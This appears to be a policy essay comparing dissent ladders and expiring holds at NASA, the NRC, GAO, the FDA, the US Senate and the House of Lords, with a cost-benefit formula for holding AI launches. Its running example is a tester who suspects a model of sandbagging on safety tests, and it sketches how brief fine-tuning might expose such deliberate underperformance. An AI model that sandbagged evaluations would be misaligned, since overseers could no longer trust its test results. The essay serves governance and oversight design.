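Under these steps, a dissent over the O-rings would have gone to Aldrich that night, with notice to Moore. But someone would have had to file it just after their employer had recommended the launch. The handbook also applies to contractors only as far as their contracts provide, so Thiokol's engineers might not have had the right to use the process. An AI company that hires outside testers would need to give them that right explicitly.

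NASA has a second chain of command, called Technical Authority, so that objectors don't have to rely on their own boss. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA applied the idea to all its programmes, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*).

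An engineering Technical Authority sits on a project's boards but receives no funding from the project. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, engineering managers at the Technical Authority's NASA centre sign their performance appraisal. Most of a project's engineers cannot hold the post, because the project funds their work. If a Technical Authority and a project manager disagree, the dispute goes up both of their reporting chains at the same time and reaches the Administrator if nobody settles it sooner.

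Hyde and colleagues also expect Technical Authorities to seek out people who may disagree with a decision and help them resolve the disagreement. This is a much better way to find dissent than Reinartz's question to the conference call, which relied on engineers to contradict the bosses who had just overruled them.

Before it had an agency-wide process, NASA saw the value of an independent advocate during a dispute over the X-43A, a prototype hypersonic aircraft. The vehicle was lost on the first flight. As the project prepared for a second, somebody emailed a dissent to the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, arguing that the project hadn't fully analysed the first flight, needed better rules for scaling ground tests up to flight conditions, and had to correct known errors in its data.

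The Center's director negotiated with the project to have these issues taken up by an existing flight readiness committee that was independent of the project. The Center then checked that the committee had investigated and responded. NASA concluded in its published lesson from the episode that the issues had received a proper review, but gave no details of what changed as a result. The case is therefore good evidence that a dissent can reach qualified people outside a project, but weak evidence that the dissent made the flight safer. NASA also warned that handling dissents could commit large resources to "phantom issues".

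NASA's process is weakest on timing. The handbook calls for a "timely" review but sets no number of days for any level, and a dissenter who gets no answer has to personally take the matter to the next level. In the meantime, the project can go ahead "at risk" if the next level of both chains is told first. NASA's safety chief can suspend work, but only in an extreme case.

Managers also complain about what Hyde and colleagues call "churn". Most often, a programme has accepted a risk but people keep arguing about it because nobody has filed a dissent that would force a decision. Sometimes the threat of filing holds up the work. A ladder helps with both problems, since a manager can invite the objector to file and get an answer. It helps less with another kind of churn they describe, in which a dissenter completes the process, loses and keeps arguing.

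### Two routes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

NRC staff have one formal process for disagreeing with a draft and another for disagreeing with a position the agency has already adopted. Under NRC rules, an employee can start the non-concurrence process by refusing to approve a draft. Employees and contractors can challenge an adopted position by filing a differing professional opinion, a process the NRC created in about 1976. An AI company could likewise have separate processes for planned launches and models already in use. Someone who thought GPT-6 Astra should never have gone on sale would need the equivalent of a differing professional opinion.

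NRC (2023) describes how the agency handles such an opinion. The submitter has a say in setting up a panel of employees who know the subject. The panel reports to a senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, who decides and gives the submitter reasons. The submitter can then appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners who run the NRC. A manager can act as a surrogate for someone who does not want to be named.

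This process was thorough but slow. The goal was a decision within 135 business days and an answer to any appeal within another 77, about ten months in all. Offices that needed longer had to ask the director of enforcement for an extension. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency did not always meet even the 135-day goal, and that it adopted much shorter targets in March 2026.

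| Route | What it challenges | Time before March 2026 | Target since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | A draft under review | 59 business days | 11–15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | An adopted position | Goal of 135 business days | 11–21 business days |

The NRC plans to save time by having reviewers work on nothing else until they finish, and by not reopening issues it has already addressed. It has also introduced a screening tool that ranks each dissent by its importance for safety. In two pilots, both non-concurrences, staff took an average of 7.5 business days. That is encouraging, but there were only two cases, and neither tested the longer process, which the NRC is trying to shorten more.

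Congress had told the agency to keep any delay in proportion to the safety significance of the dissent, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, also recommended scaling the response to significance. This is sensible for disputes over paperwork but riskier for an unquantified concern, because somebody has to judge how serious the concern is before anyone has investigated it. Reinartz made that kind of judgement when he didn't tell Aldrich about the O-ring concern.

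The number of cases is small. According to NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. The agency had decided 24 of them, and the submitter had withdrawn one. Nuclear News reports that staff use the two routes combined about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. Dissent has therefore not overwhelmed the NRC, although a single case could cause a long delay. The figures do not show how often the dissenters won.

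One recent dissent did reach the commissioners of the NRC. In a paper proposing changes to nuclear plant inspections, staff noted a non-concurrence over how inspectors decide whether a problem is more than minor. In what appears to be the same case, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm article, reports that the commissioners approved the staff's proposal in March 2026 and gave directions for revising the criteria. It is unclear whether those directions favoured the dissenter. But unlike Aldrich and Moore, the commissioners had a paper that recorded the disagreement.

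Diplomats who disagree with a policy can use the State Department's Dissent Channel to put their case to the department's leadership, but the department promises them only a reply. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes channels that report dissent to leaders, who have little obligation to respond, from channels that try to resolve it. Agencies generally use the second kind for technical disputes, as the NRC does.

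A panel could investigate some objections to an AI launch, such as a claim that the model is sandbagging. Other objections are partly about values, such as one over how much flattery a chatbot should offer lonely people. A panel could not settle these, and a reasoned reply may be the most a company can promise.

### Fear of retaliation

The low number of filings at the NRC might mean that staff rarely disagree seriously with the agency, or that they are afraid to say so. The evidence of fear is long-standing. In 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found that staff feared reprisals for filing. The consultancy Towers Watson (2012) surveyed employees and found that scores on negative reactions to people who disagreed with managers or colleagues had worsened significantly. A focus-group participant quoted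 in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* described an unwritten policy against refusing to concur. In 2016 the Inspector General's office reported that employees still worried about the consequences of using either route.

The evidence that managers actually retaliated is weaker. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75% of participants in an internal survey said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting formally. Utility Dive reports that in a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions, every respondent felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. But the second group was so small that the NRC withheld the figures to protect people's identities. Both surveys also recorded what objectors believed, and some may have received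 poor reviews for other reasons or already been on bad terms with their managers.

In a study included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the agency's enforcement office concluded that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. The NRC had also reported in 2014 that most staff would be willing to file a differing professional opinion. An agency has an interest in reaching such conclusions about itself, though the enforcement office conceded there was room for improvement.

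Which account is right may not matter much to someone deciding whether to object, because that person knows only what colleagues think happened to the last objector. The enforcement office treated perceived reprisal as just as important as actual reprisal, since either can keep people quiet. A company with a similar process should therefore not take a lack of filings as proof that its staff are content.

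The NRC forbids retaliation, but people still fear it. The law may not help much either. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that, according to the US Office of Special Counsel, it is "untested" whether whistleblower protections cover dissent channels. A surrogate helps hide who objected, but colleagues in a small testing team might guess from the concern itself. Technical Authority offers firmer protection because the project neither funds nor appraises the person who argues the case. An AI company could do something similar by letting a safety lead outside the product team take over a tester's objection.

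### Ladders for AI projects

The hypothetical tester who suspects sandbagging ten days before a launch has between six and eight working days. That is shorter than even the NRC's new target of 11, and about the length of its two pilots. A company could fit three levels into six working days at two days each, but only if an objection moves up automatically when nobody at a level answers in time. If the tester has to chase a reply and then lodge an appeal, one manager's holiday could use up all the time before the launch.

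*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ladder with deadlines for independent supervisors working inside AI companies. A supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person in the company, then to the board and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. At the top, someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop a few specified actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company paid its own. Each company would publish a map of who holds which powers and who can override them.

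Since this ladder is for supervisors, the tester would first have to persuade one to raise the objection. Some good objections would fail because no supervisor would agree to raise them. The others would have an advocate with more standing than a junior employee, just as the X-43A dissenter had the Engineering and Safety Center as an advocate.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for staff and contractors on a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. It would largely follow the NRC's, with surrogates and a right of appeal, and the internal audit team might supply the reviewers. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run if danger seemed imminent, but would need approval from increasingly senior people to keep it halted. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour,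 and the case might reach the board a few hours later.

This reverses NASA's arrangement, under which a project can continue while the dissenter escalates the objection. Someone could use the power for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk because a pause of more than an hour would need senior approval, and suggests that staff could instead request a pause and get a quick ruling.

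A more general objection to ladders is that they get a warning to the right person without making that person act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that an ability to warn is not control, and NASA's leaders heard two recorded objections in full before a 2006 shuttle launch and went ahead anyway. Giving somebody at the top the power to stop a launch is only a partial answer. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

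How much this objection matters depends on what the people at the top are missing. The night before the Challenger launch, they had the power to stop it but didn't know about the engineers' warning, so passing it on would probably have been enough. Whoever made OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o, by contrast, already knew that some testers were uneasy. A ladder might have brought in someone more senior, but that person would have seen the same good scores, and the testers would have had nothing to add without more time.

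## How do holds that expire work, and have they stalled decisions elsewhere?

A time-limited hold gives an objector more time. Since the 1980s, companies that lose a competition for a US government contract have been able to pause the contract by filing a protest, and these protests show how a hold with a deadline works. Drug regulators and legislatures also have holds, some with no end date.

### What a company has to decide

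A company that allows holds must first decide whether someone like the tester who suspects sandbagging can place one alone. Requiring a second person to agree would filter out some weak objections, but in a small team that person may be the manager who wants to launch. The company must also decide what the tester has to write down. The name of the launch, the suspected harm and the work that might confirm it would be enough to start. If the company also required a test score, the tester could not provide one.

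The hold needs an end date and someone who can change it. The date should depend on how long the work takes and the consequences of delay. A tester who can renew the hold at will could block the launch indefinitely, while a product manager who can lift it could launch without waiting for the tester. A safety lead outside the product team could instead renew the hold when the tester has learned something that justifies more time, and end it early once the question is settled.

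If nobody investigates during the hold, the same people will have the same argument a week later. For suspected sandbagging, a researcher could briefly train the model on tasks like those in the safety tests and check whether its score rises more than such brief training should explain. That takes computing power, access to the model and several days of a researcher's time, so the company has to decide in advance who will provide them.

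Finally, the company has to choose the expiry default, meaning what happens if the hold runs out and nobody has acted. This determines whether the tester or the decision owner has to act. Suppose the hold lasts five working days. If the launch then proceeds, the tester has five days to produce evidence or persuade someone to renew the hold, and a product team that wants to launch can use up that time by being slow to hand over the model. If the matter is escalated, the decision owner has to get a ruling before launching, and the tester can be slow without the launch going ahead. A company can reduce both incentives to delay by stopping the clock while the tester waits for access, and by letting the hold lapse if the tester doesn't do the agreed work.

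A company that uses escalation still has to choose a default, because the last person in the escalation chain may not act either. Without a default, the hold could last indefinitely.

### How a procurement protest works

A company that loses a competition for a US government contract, or thinks the contract's terms are unfair, can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government on behalf of Congress. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a timely protest normally triggers an automatic stay before anyone has judged its merits. The agency has to wait to award the contract, or the winner has to stop work if it has already been awarded.

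To get this hold, a protester generally has to file within ten days of the award or five days of its debriefing, a session in which the agency explains to a losing bidder why it lost. The agency then has 30 days to send GAO a report answering the protest, along with the relevant documents. The protester has ten days to comment on the report, and GAO will normally dismiss the protest if it doesn't. GAO must decide within 100 days of the filing.

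Neither side can win by staying silent during the hold. GAO faces the final deadline and has no stake in the contract. If GAO denies the protest, the agency goes ahead. If GAO sustains the protest, it recommends a remedy, such as evaluating the bids again. The agency can refuse, but GAO must then report the refusal to Congress.

GAO (2025) stated that it had decided every protest within its 100-day deadline in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. For fiscal year 2026, it again reported meeting every deadline, but some of those deadlines had been extended. A government shutdown stopped its work on protests for 43 days in October and November 2025, so it gave the 249 open cases up to 43 more days. A hold with a firm end date can therefore run six weeks over if the people who have to decide are away. An AI company would need a deputy for anyone with the power to end a hold.

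Most protests finish well before the deadline. *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (Arena, Persons and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study that Congress ordered, analysed 11,459 protest actions against defence agencies between 2008 and 2016. GAO closed them in 41 days on average and resolved 70% of cases in under 60 days. Complex cases that went to a decision usually took 90 to 100 days.

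### How often protesters are right

GAO publishes the results for each fiscal year. The number of cases filed includes a few requests for costs or for reconsideration.

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decided on the merits | Sustained | Protesters who got some relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 (15%) | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 (13%) | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 (31%) | 57% |
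| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 (16%) | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 (14%) | 52% |

*Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's summary, attributes the jump in 2023 largely to one big procurement that drew many protests.

The last two columns differ because agencies often change course before GAO rules, for example by re-evaluating the bids. GAO calls this corrective action and counts it as relief. In 2025 more than 800 protests ended that way, while GAO sustained 53. Most of the protests that changed anything did so by getting an agency to reconsider its own decision.

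Agencies don't have to give their reasons for corrective action, so it's hard to say how many protesters were right. Some agencies will have found a real mistake, while others may have thought it quicker to redo a step than to defend it. GAO upheld about 3% of the protests it closed in 2025, and about half of them brought the protester some relief, so the share that identified a real error probably lies between the two. An AI company would face the same difficulty if it judged its holds by how often the launch changed afterwards, because a manager may add a safeguard either because the tester found a fault or just to get the launch moving.

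### An objection that came too late

An Air Force purchase shows what can happen to a valid objection when there is no hold. The Air Force wanted portable satellite terminals and required bidders to have them certified for use on a military satellite network before submitting proposals. It then ordered terminals for about $180 million from iGov, which still had to modify them and get them certified again. A competitor, ATP Gov, had offered fully certified terminals for about $300 million. ATP Gov protested, but not within five days of its debriefing, so there was no automatic stay and iGov kept working.

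GAO sustained ATP's protest in December 2024. The Air Force did not dispute the facts or the law, but it refused to reopen the competition. It argued that cancelling iGov's order after several months of work would be expensive and that the delay would harm national security. GAO replied that the Air Force had made those costs worse by letting iGov continue for more than a month after the ruling before asking for a different remedy. ATP recovered the cost of its protest, but GAO considered that ATP had been left with no effective relief.

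The Air Force did get the cheaper terminals, so the outcome may not have hurt the government, but GAO was judging whether the competition had been fair. The case is still a warning about launching a product while promising to consider objections to it. By the time anyone agrees with the objector, users may depend on the product, and the disruption of withdrawing it becomes a new reason to keep it.

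### Overriding a stay

An agency that cannot wait for GAO may override the stay. A senior procurement official must find in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances require it or, if the agency has already awarded the contract, that continuing the contract is in the best interests of the United States. The protester can challenge this finding in the Court of Federal Claims.

The court has upheld some overrides and struck down others. In *Reilly's Wholesale Produce v. United States* (2006), it rejected an override for a contract to supply fresh fruit and vegetables. Among other things, it asked whether the agency had reasonable alternatives to going ahead. An official who signs an override must therefore expect that a judge may read it.

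Arena and colleagues found that defence agencies seldom use overrides. The threat of a court case may discourage them, or they may have little need to override, since most protests end within two months and an agency can often extend an old contract in the meantime. The figures don't show how much each of these explanations matters. They do show that the power to override has not made the stay meaningless, which was a reasonable fear because the decision owner can lift the hold.

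### Frivolous protests

Defence officials told RAND that companies use protests to hold up awards. They complained that protesters make too many weak allegations and have too long to file them. They were particularly suspicious of companies that hold the current contract and have lost the competition for the next one. Such a company may get paid to continue the work until GAO decides, so it can profit from the delay even if its protest fails.

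Industry representatives thought that protests kept the government honest and that companies would bid less often without them. They also blamed some protests on the agencies, saying that the worst debriefings were skimpy, evasive or adversarial, and that a company that couldn't learn why it had lost might protest to find out.

RAND's data mostly support the industry's view. Companies protested to GAO over less than 0.3% of defence contracts. The number of protests roughly doubled between 2008 and 2016, but the proportion that brought relief stayed stable, which Arena and colleagues took as a sign that companies were unlikely to protest without merit. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because an agency in a hurry may also give way to a weak protest. The 0.3% figure also understates the effect on important purchases, since large contracts tend to attract more protests.

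Congress has nevertheless kept returning to the subject. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists inquiries or proposals to restrict protests in the defence legislation for 2009, 2017 and 2025, and recommendations by an advisory panel in 2019 that Congress did not adopt. In the 2025 legislation, Congress asked for a proposal to make unsuccessful protesters of defence contracts pay costs, and for a stricter test of what a protest must contain.

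GAO (2025) replied to Congress in July 2025. According to the legal news site Mondaq, GAO said that there wasn't enough data to work out what a protest costs, and that protests against defence procurements had fallen by 48%. It did propose asking protesters for more credible support for their allegations in all protests, not only defence ones. Even so, *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), an opinion piece by three lawyers in Washington Technology, reports that the defence legislation for 2026 included financial penalties for unsuccessful protesters in certain circumstances. The lawyers saw no wave of frivolous protests to justify the penalties. Government contracts lawyers have an interest in saying so, but total filings support them. Bleicher and colleagues put the 2025 figure 39% below the 2016 peak.

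Protests have clearly not halted federal purchasing. It is less certain whether they are worth the time and money the government spends on them, because RAND lacked the data to measure either that spending or their effect on procurements. An AI company that introduced holds could avoid this gap with little effort by recording from the start how long each hold lasted, how many hours people spent on it and what changed as a result.

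RAND advised Congress to be careful about shortening the 100-day limit, because complex cases need most of that time. It also recommended a faster process for contracts worth less than $100,000, which accounted for about 8% of the protest actions at GAO. A company could similarly give a small update a shorter hold than a new model.

### Clinical holds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines a wait that applies to every applicant with a hold that has no end date. A company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends the FDA an application and waits 30 days. If it hears nothing, it can begin. If the FDA's reviewers think that the volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, they can impose a clinical hold during the 30 days or after the trial has begun. They can also impose one if they don't have enough information to assess the risk, so they can act on a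 concern before anyone has quantified it or proved that the drug is dangerous.

In return, the FDA must give the company its reasons in writing within 30 days of imposing the hold. Once the company sends a complete response, the FDA has another 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it. But if the FDA misses that deadline, the hold stays in place and the trial still cannot go ahead, so nearly all the burden stays with the company. If every trial under an application has been on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

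Clinical holds are much more common than procurement protests. In a 2016 paper, Lapteva and Pariser, two FDA researchers, found that about 9% of the applications the agency's drug centre had received in one year had gone on hold. Information on how long holds last is harder to find, because the FDA has generally kept trial applications confidential and much of what is public comes from companies.

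Two well-known cases show how much the length of a hold can vary. In August 2009 the FDA stopped Geron's planned trial of a spinal injury treatment made from embryonic stem cells, after the company found small cysts in some treated animals. Geron ran another animal study and developed better checks on the cells, and the FDA lifted the hold at the end of July 2010. Testing of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine stopped worldwide in September 2020 after a volunteer in Britain fell ill. British regulators let it resume within a week, but in the United States it stayed on hold until late October.

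Geron's hold lasted almost a year, but it turned a worrying observation into specific tests that the company could pass. The vaccine case is less reassuring, because regulators reviewing the same illness took very different amounts of time. During a pandemic, a delay of several weeks can cause deaths, and so can resuming too early.

The case for letting a tester inside an AI company stop a launch indefinitely is weaker than the case for giving the FDA that kind of power. The FDA is an accountable public regulator with expert reviewers working on each application, and a single tester lacks its authority and staff. However, a company could copy the FDA's timetable for replies. Once the product team has answered every point in an objection, the tester would have a few days to accept the answer or say in writing what is still missing.

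### Senate holds

In the US Senate, a hold has no end date and nobody has to do any work while it lasts. The Senate saves time by approving routine business by unanimous consent, so a senator can block a bill or a nomination by telling party leaders that he or she will object. The leaders can hold formal votes instead, but each one takes hours or days of the Senate's time.

For most of 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville blocked the promotions of senior military officers. He was protesting against the Pentagon's policy of paying travel costs for service members who had to travel for an abortion, and the officers had no power to change that policy. By August the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps were all without a confirmed chief. The Senate voted separately on a few of the most senior officers, but voting on all of them this way would have taken months. In December, Tuberville gave up most of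 his holds under pressure from his own party, although the Pentagon had not changed its policy. The Senate then confirmed about 425 officers at once.

Tuberville only had to state an objection, and the Senate then needed days of work to overcome it. His hold also covered hundreds of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. An AI company can guard against both problems by limiting a hold to the launch that the objector is worried about, and by requiring the objector to help with the investigation. It should do so partly for the objectors' sake, because people who use a hold too freely can lose it. In 2025, after long delays to civilian nominees, the Senate's majority changed its procedures so that it could confirm many of them in a single vote.

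### The House of Lords

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, could once veto almost any bill. Since 1911 it has been able to delay most bills but not block them. Under the current rules, which date from 1949, if the Lords reject a bill, the elected House of Commons can pass it again in the next session and it can become law without the Lords' consent. At least a year must pass between the first main debate on the bill in the Commons and the final vote there. For bills purely about taxes or spending, the delay is one month. The Lords can still veto any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, which would let the Commons postpone an election.

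When the delay ends, the bill can become law only if the Commons votes for it again, knowing what the Lords objected to. That suggests another default for an AI company when a hold expires, in which the launch is neither allowed to proceed nor escalated until the decision owner decides again whether to launch. This adds little work, and it prevents a launch from going ahead just because nobody was paying attention when the hold expired.

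Between 1949 and 2025, only four acts became law without the Lords' consent, including the ban on hunting with dogs in 2004. The delaying power still mattered for other bills. The Lords often gave way, but governments also often accepted changes to avoid losing a year. The power is stronger near an election, when a government that has to wait may no longer be in office to try again. An AI company's hold would likewise have more effect just before a conference or a competitor's release, even if it lasted no longer than usual.

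| Hold | Who can start it | What ends it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement stay | A bidder who protests in time | GAO's decision, a withdrawal or an override | The contract waits, but GAO must decide within 100 days |
| Clinical hold | The FDA | The FDA lifts it | The trial stays stopped |
| Senate hold | Any senator | The senator gives up or the Senate holds formal votes | The nomination waits |
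| Lords' delay | A majority of the Lords | The Commons passes the bill again after the required delay | The bill fails |

### Anthropic's two pauses

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two pauses that don't depend on anyone objecting. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as a sequel to a September essay in which Amodei called for AI development to slow down.

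Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay was not a response to an incident or to "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred".

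The strength of this pause is the work planned for it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. But "at least six weeks" is a minimum, whereas a time-limited hold has a maximum. The announcement also gives no test for whether the higher standard has been met. The people who imposed the delay can extend or end it. This gives Anthropic flexibility, but an employee who thinks January is too early has no particular right to more time.

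The second pause is the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more capable). Anthropic is treating this rule as an experiment.

A fixed wait has some advantages over a hold triggered by an objection. Nobody has to speak up and risk a manager's displeasure, and nobody can abuse it to block a particular project. It also gives people time to notice a fault before they have any reason to suspect one, which a hold triggered by an objection cannot do. People can plan other work around the wait because they know about it in advance.

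But a fixed wait also delays models that nobody has objected to. Suppose a company finishes ten models in a year. If it waits 14 days before launching each one, it waits 140 days in total, even if nothing is wrong with any of them. If it waits 14 days only when testers object, and they object to two models, it waits 28 days. However, the other eight models then get no extra scrutiny, and one of them may have a fault that a tester would have found with more time. A fixed wait also gives testers no more time with a suspicious model than with an ordinary one. After a few uneventful waits, staff may start to treat the period as idle time.

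The FDA avoids the choice by using both a 30-day wait, which gives reviewers a chance to find problems in every application, and a clinical hold, which gives them more time for the few that need it. Anthropic could do something similar by letting a recorded objection extend its 14-day wait. Even an extended wait would not help the tester in the example, because the wait currently applies to capabilities research inside the company and not to public releases.

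### What doesn't carry over from procurement

A losing bidder who protests successfully could win the contract, and an incumbent may earn money even from a protest that fails. An employee who objects to a launch usually has no similar reward and may fear missing a promotion, as staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. So the main danger inside a company is probably too few objections. A penalty for being wrong, like the one Congress has introduced for some protesters, would discourage them further.

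Employees can still have other motives, and those who want all training to stop could in good faith place a hold on every launch. A rule against reusing the same grounds without new evidence would address most of this problem while letting employees object on new grounds.

GAO's task is also easier than judging an AI launch. It asks whether an agency followed the law and its own published criteria, and it can usually find the answer in documents. A protest must state its legal and factual grounds, so GAO would dismiss one based only on a sense that something was slightly wrong with the winning bid. Procurement is therefore good evidence that a deadline works for disputes with a known standard, but little evidence about unquantified concerns, such as a tester's suspicion that a model is sandbagging, which even a long hold might not resolve.

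GAO is independent of the agencies whose decisions it reviews, and a court can overturn the agencies' overrides. A safety lead who rules on a hold works for the same chief executive as the product team. Giving the lead a fixed term or direct access to the board would help, but would not make them as independent as GAO.

The timetables are the hardest part for an AI company to copy. Defence protests take 41 days on average, according to RAND. That is almost the six weeks that Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A defence agency can often extend an old contract while it waits, and no competitor will take its place. An AI company facing a delay that long for each objection would have a strong incentive to override the hold every time, or to discourage its staff from placing one.

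## How long should a launch be held?

The best length for a hold depends on how much another day of checking is likely to reveal and how much another day of delay costs. Six weeks for every objection would be too slow for an AI company, and an hour would settle almost nothing. A simple formula shows how to weigh the value of more checking against the cost of delay. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

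### A day of checking against a day of delay

Suppose a tester objects to a launch, and the company will go ahead unless someone confirms the concern first. Let p be the chance that the concern is right, H the loss that the company and its users avoid if someone confirms it before the launch, and c the loss from each day of delay. H and c can be in any unit that lets the company compare harm with delay, such as thousands of dollars.

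If the concern is right, T days of checking have a 1 − exp(−T/τ) chance of confirming it. Here exp is the exponential function, and a larger τ means slower checking. When τ is 5, one day gives an 18% chance of confirming a true concern, five days give 63% and ten days give 86%. The expected value of the hold, minus the cost of the delay, is:

pH(1 − exp(−T/τ)) − cT

The company should keep checking until another day would cost more than it is likely to gain. The best length for the hold is T* = τ ln(pH/(cτ)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If pH is no greater than cτ, the company should not hold the launch at all.

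When H = 500, c = 4 and τ = 5, the best hold for a concern with a 10% chance of being right is about 4.6 days. A hold of that length confirms a true concern 60% of the time, so the expected gain is 10% × 60% × 500 = 30, compared with a loss of 18 from the delay. At a 5% chance, the best hold is about 1.1 days, and the expected gain barely exceeds the loss. At 4% or less, there should be no hold.

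Software engineers have used the same formula since around 1980 to decide when to stop testing a program. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates Goel and Okumoto's version, which uses the expected number of faults instead of the chance of a single one, and replaces H with the extra cost of fixing a fault after release. It has the same awkward consequence that, if delay is expensive enough, the cheapest policy is not to test at all.

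If the company could learn immediately whether the tester was right, that information would be worth pH, or 50 in the first example. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for funding trials of AI systems, treats this value, the value of perfect information, only as an upper limit. It recommends against a trial if what that specific trial could teach is worth less than the trial costs, unless there is another reason to run it. In the example, the information from the hold is worth 30.

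A hold is useless if the product team will launch regardless of what the check finds. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) similarly prove that when a company monitors AI agents already in use, evaluation has no value if the company cannot change its repairs in response. Before placing a hold, the company should therefore decide which findings would change the launch.

Checking delays a launch much less if the tester objects early. The hypothetical tester who suspects sandbagging has ten days before the launch, and checking during those days doesn't delay it. If τ is 5, the company has an 86% chance of confirming a true concern by the launch date. If it finds nothing by then, the remaining doubt is too small to justify a hold. But a researcher would have to start straight away, and checking for sandbagging may take longer than a τ of 5 implies.

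### Why most holds should find nothing

If a company places ten holds like the first one, it can expect a total gain of about 300 for a cost of about 183, even though nine of the ten concerns will be wrong on average. A manager who looked only at the false alarms might abolish a policy whose expected gain exceeds its cost. A 4.6-day hold breaks even when only about one concern in sixteen is right.

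The record can look even worse than that, because each hold has only a 6% chance of confirming a concern (a 10% chance that the concern is right, times a 60% chance of catching it). If the concerns are independent, ten holds in a row will find nothing 54% of the time, and twenty will find nothing 29% of the time. A hundred in a row would find nothing only about 0.2% of the time if the estimates were right, so after that many the company could conclude that its testers were wrong more often than it had assumed, or that its checks were poor.

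It makes more sense to compare the total cost of the holds with the harm they prevented. Because that harm never happened, the company will have to estimate it, which it can do from the faults that testers confirmed. The company should also count the objections it did not investigate that turned out to be right.

If 4.6 days of checking find nothing, the chance that the tester's concern is right falls from 10% to about 4%, roughly the point at which further checking stops being worthwhile. This supports the rule that a tester needs new evidence to renew a hold.

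### Launches that a company can and cannot undo

OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o once it had decided to. If a quick rollback would prevent most of the harm, a hold prevents less additional harm. Suppose being able to roll back cuts H from 500 to 150. A concern with a 10% chance of being right then no longer justifies a hold, because pH falls from 50 to 15, which is less than the cτ of 20.

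Published weights are at the other extreme. In July 2025, when OpenAI delayed its open-weight model for more safety tests, Sam Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. That made a longer delay easier to justify than it would have been for a chatbot update. But Altman also said OpenAI did not know how long the tests would take, so the delay had no end date.

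The table keeps c at 4 and τ at 5, and assumes that H rises to 2,000 when the company cannot recall the model.

| Launch | H | Chance of being right above which a hold pays | Best hold at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot update with a quick rollback | 150 | 13% | None |
| Update that is harder to undo | 500 | 4% | 4.6 days |
| Release of model weights | 2,000 | 1% | 11.5 days |

Economists have reached similar conclusions about society's adoption of AI as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that this depends on how people learn. If harms become visible only when people use AI, people learn nothing about them by waiting, and faster adoption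 can be better as long as society can reverse it.

Gans's model has two periods. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If society can reverse adoption, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance that the technology is harmful. If it can't, full adoption from the start is best only up to about a 15% chance. The gap comes from option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

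Gans's reply is relevant when a tester says only that a chatbot feels "off". If a few testers could not find the fault in another week, a reversible release to some users might reveal it sooner than a hold would. But researchers can investigate a concern about sandbagging inside the company, so there is less reason to test it on the public.

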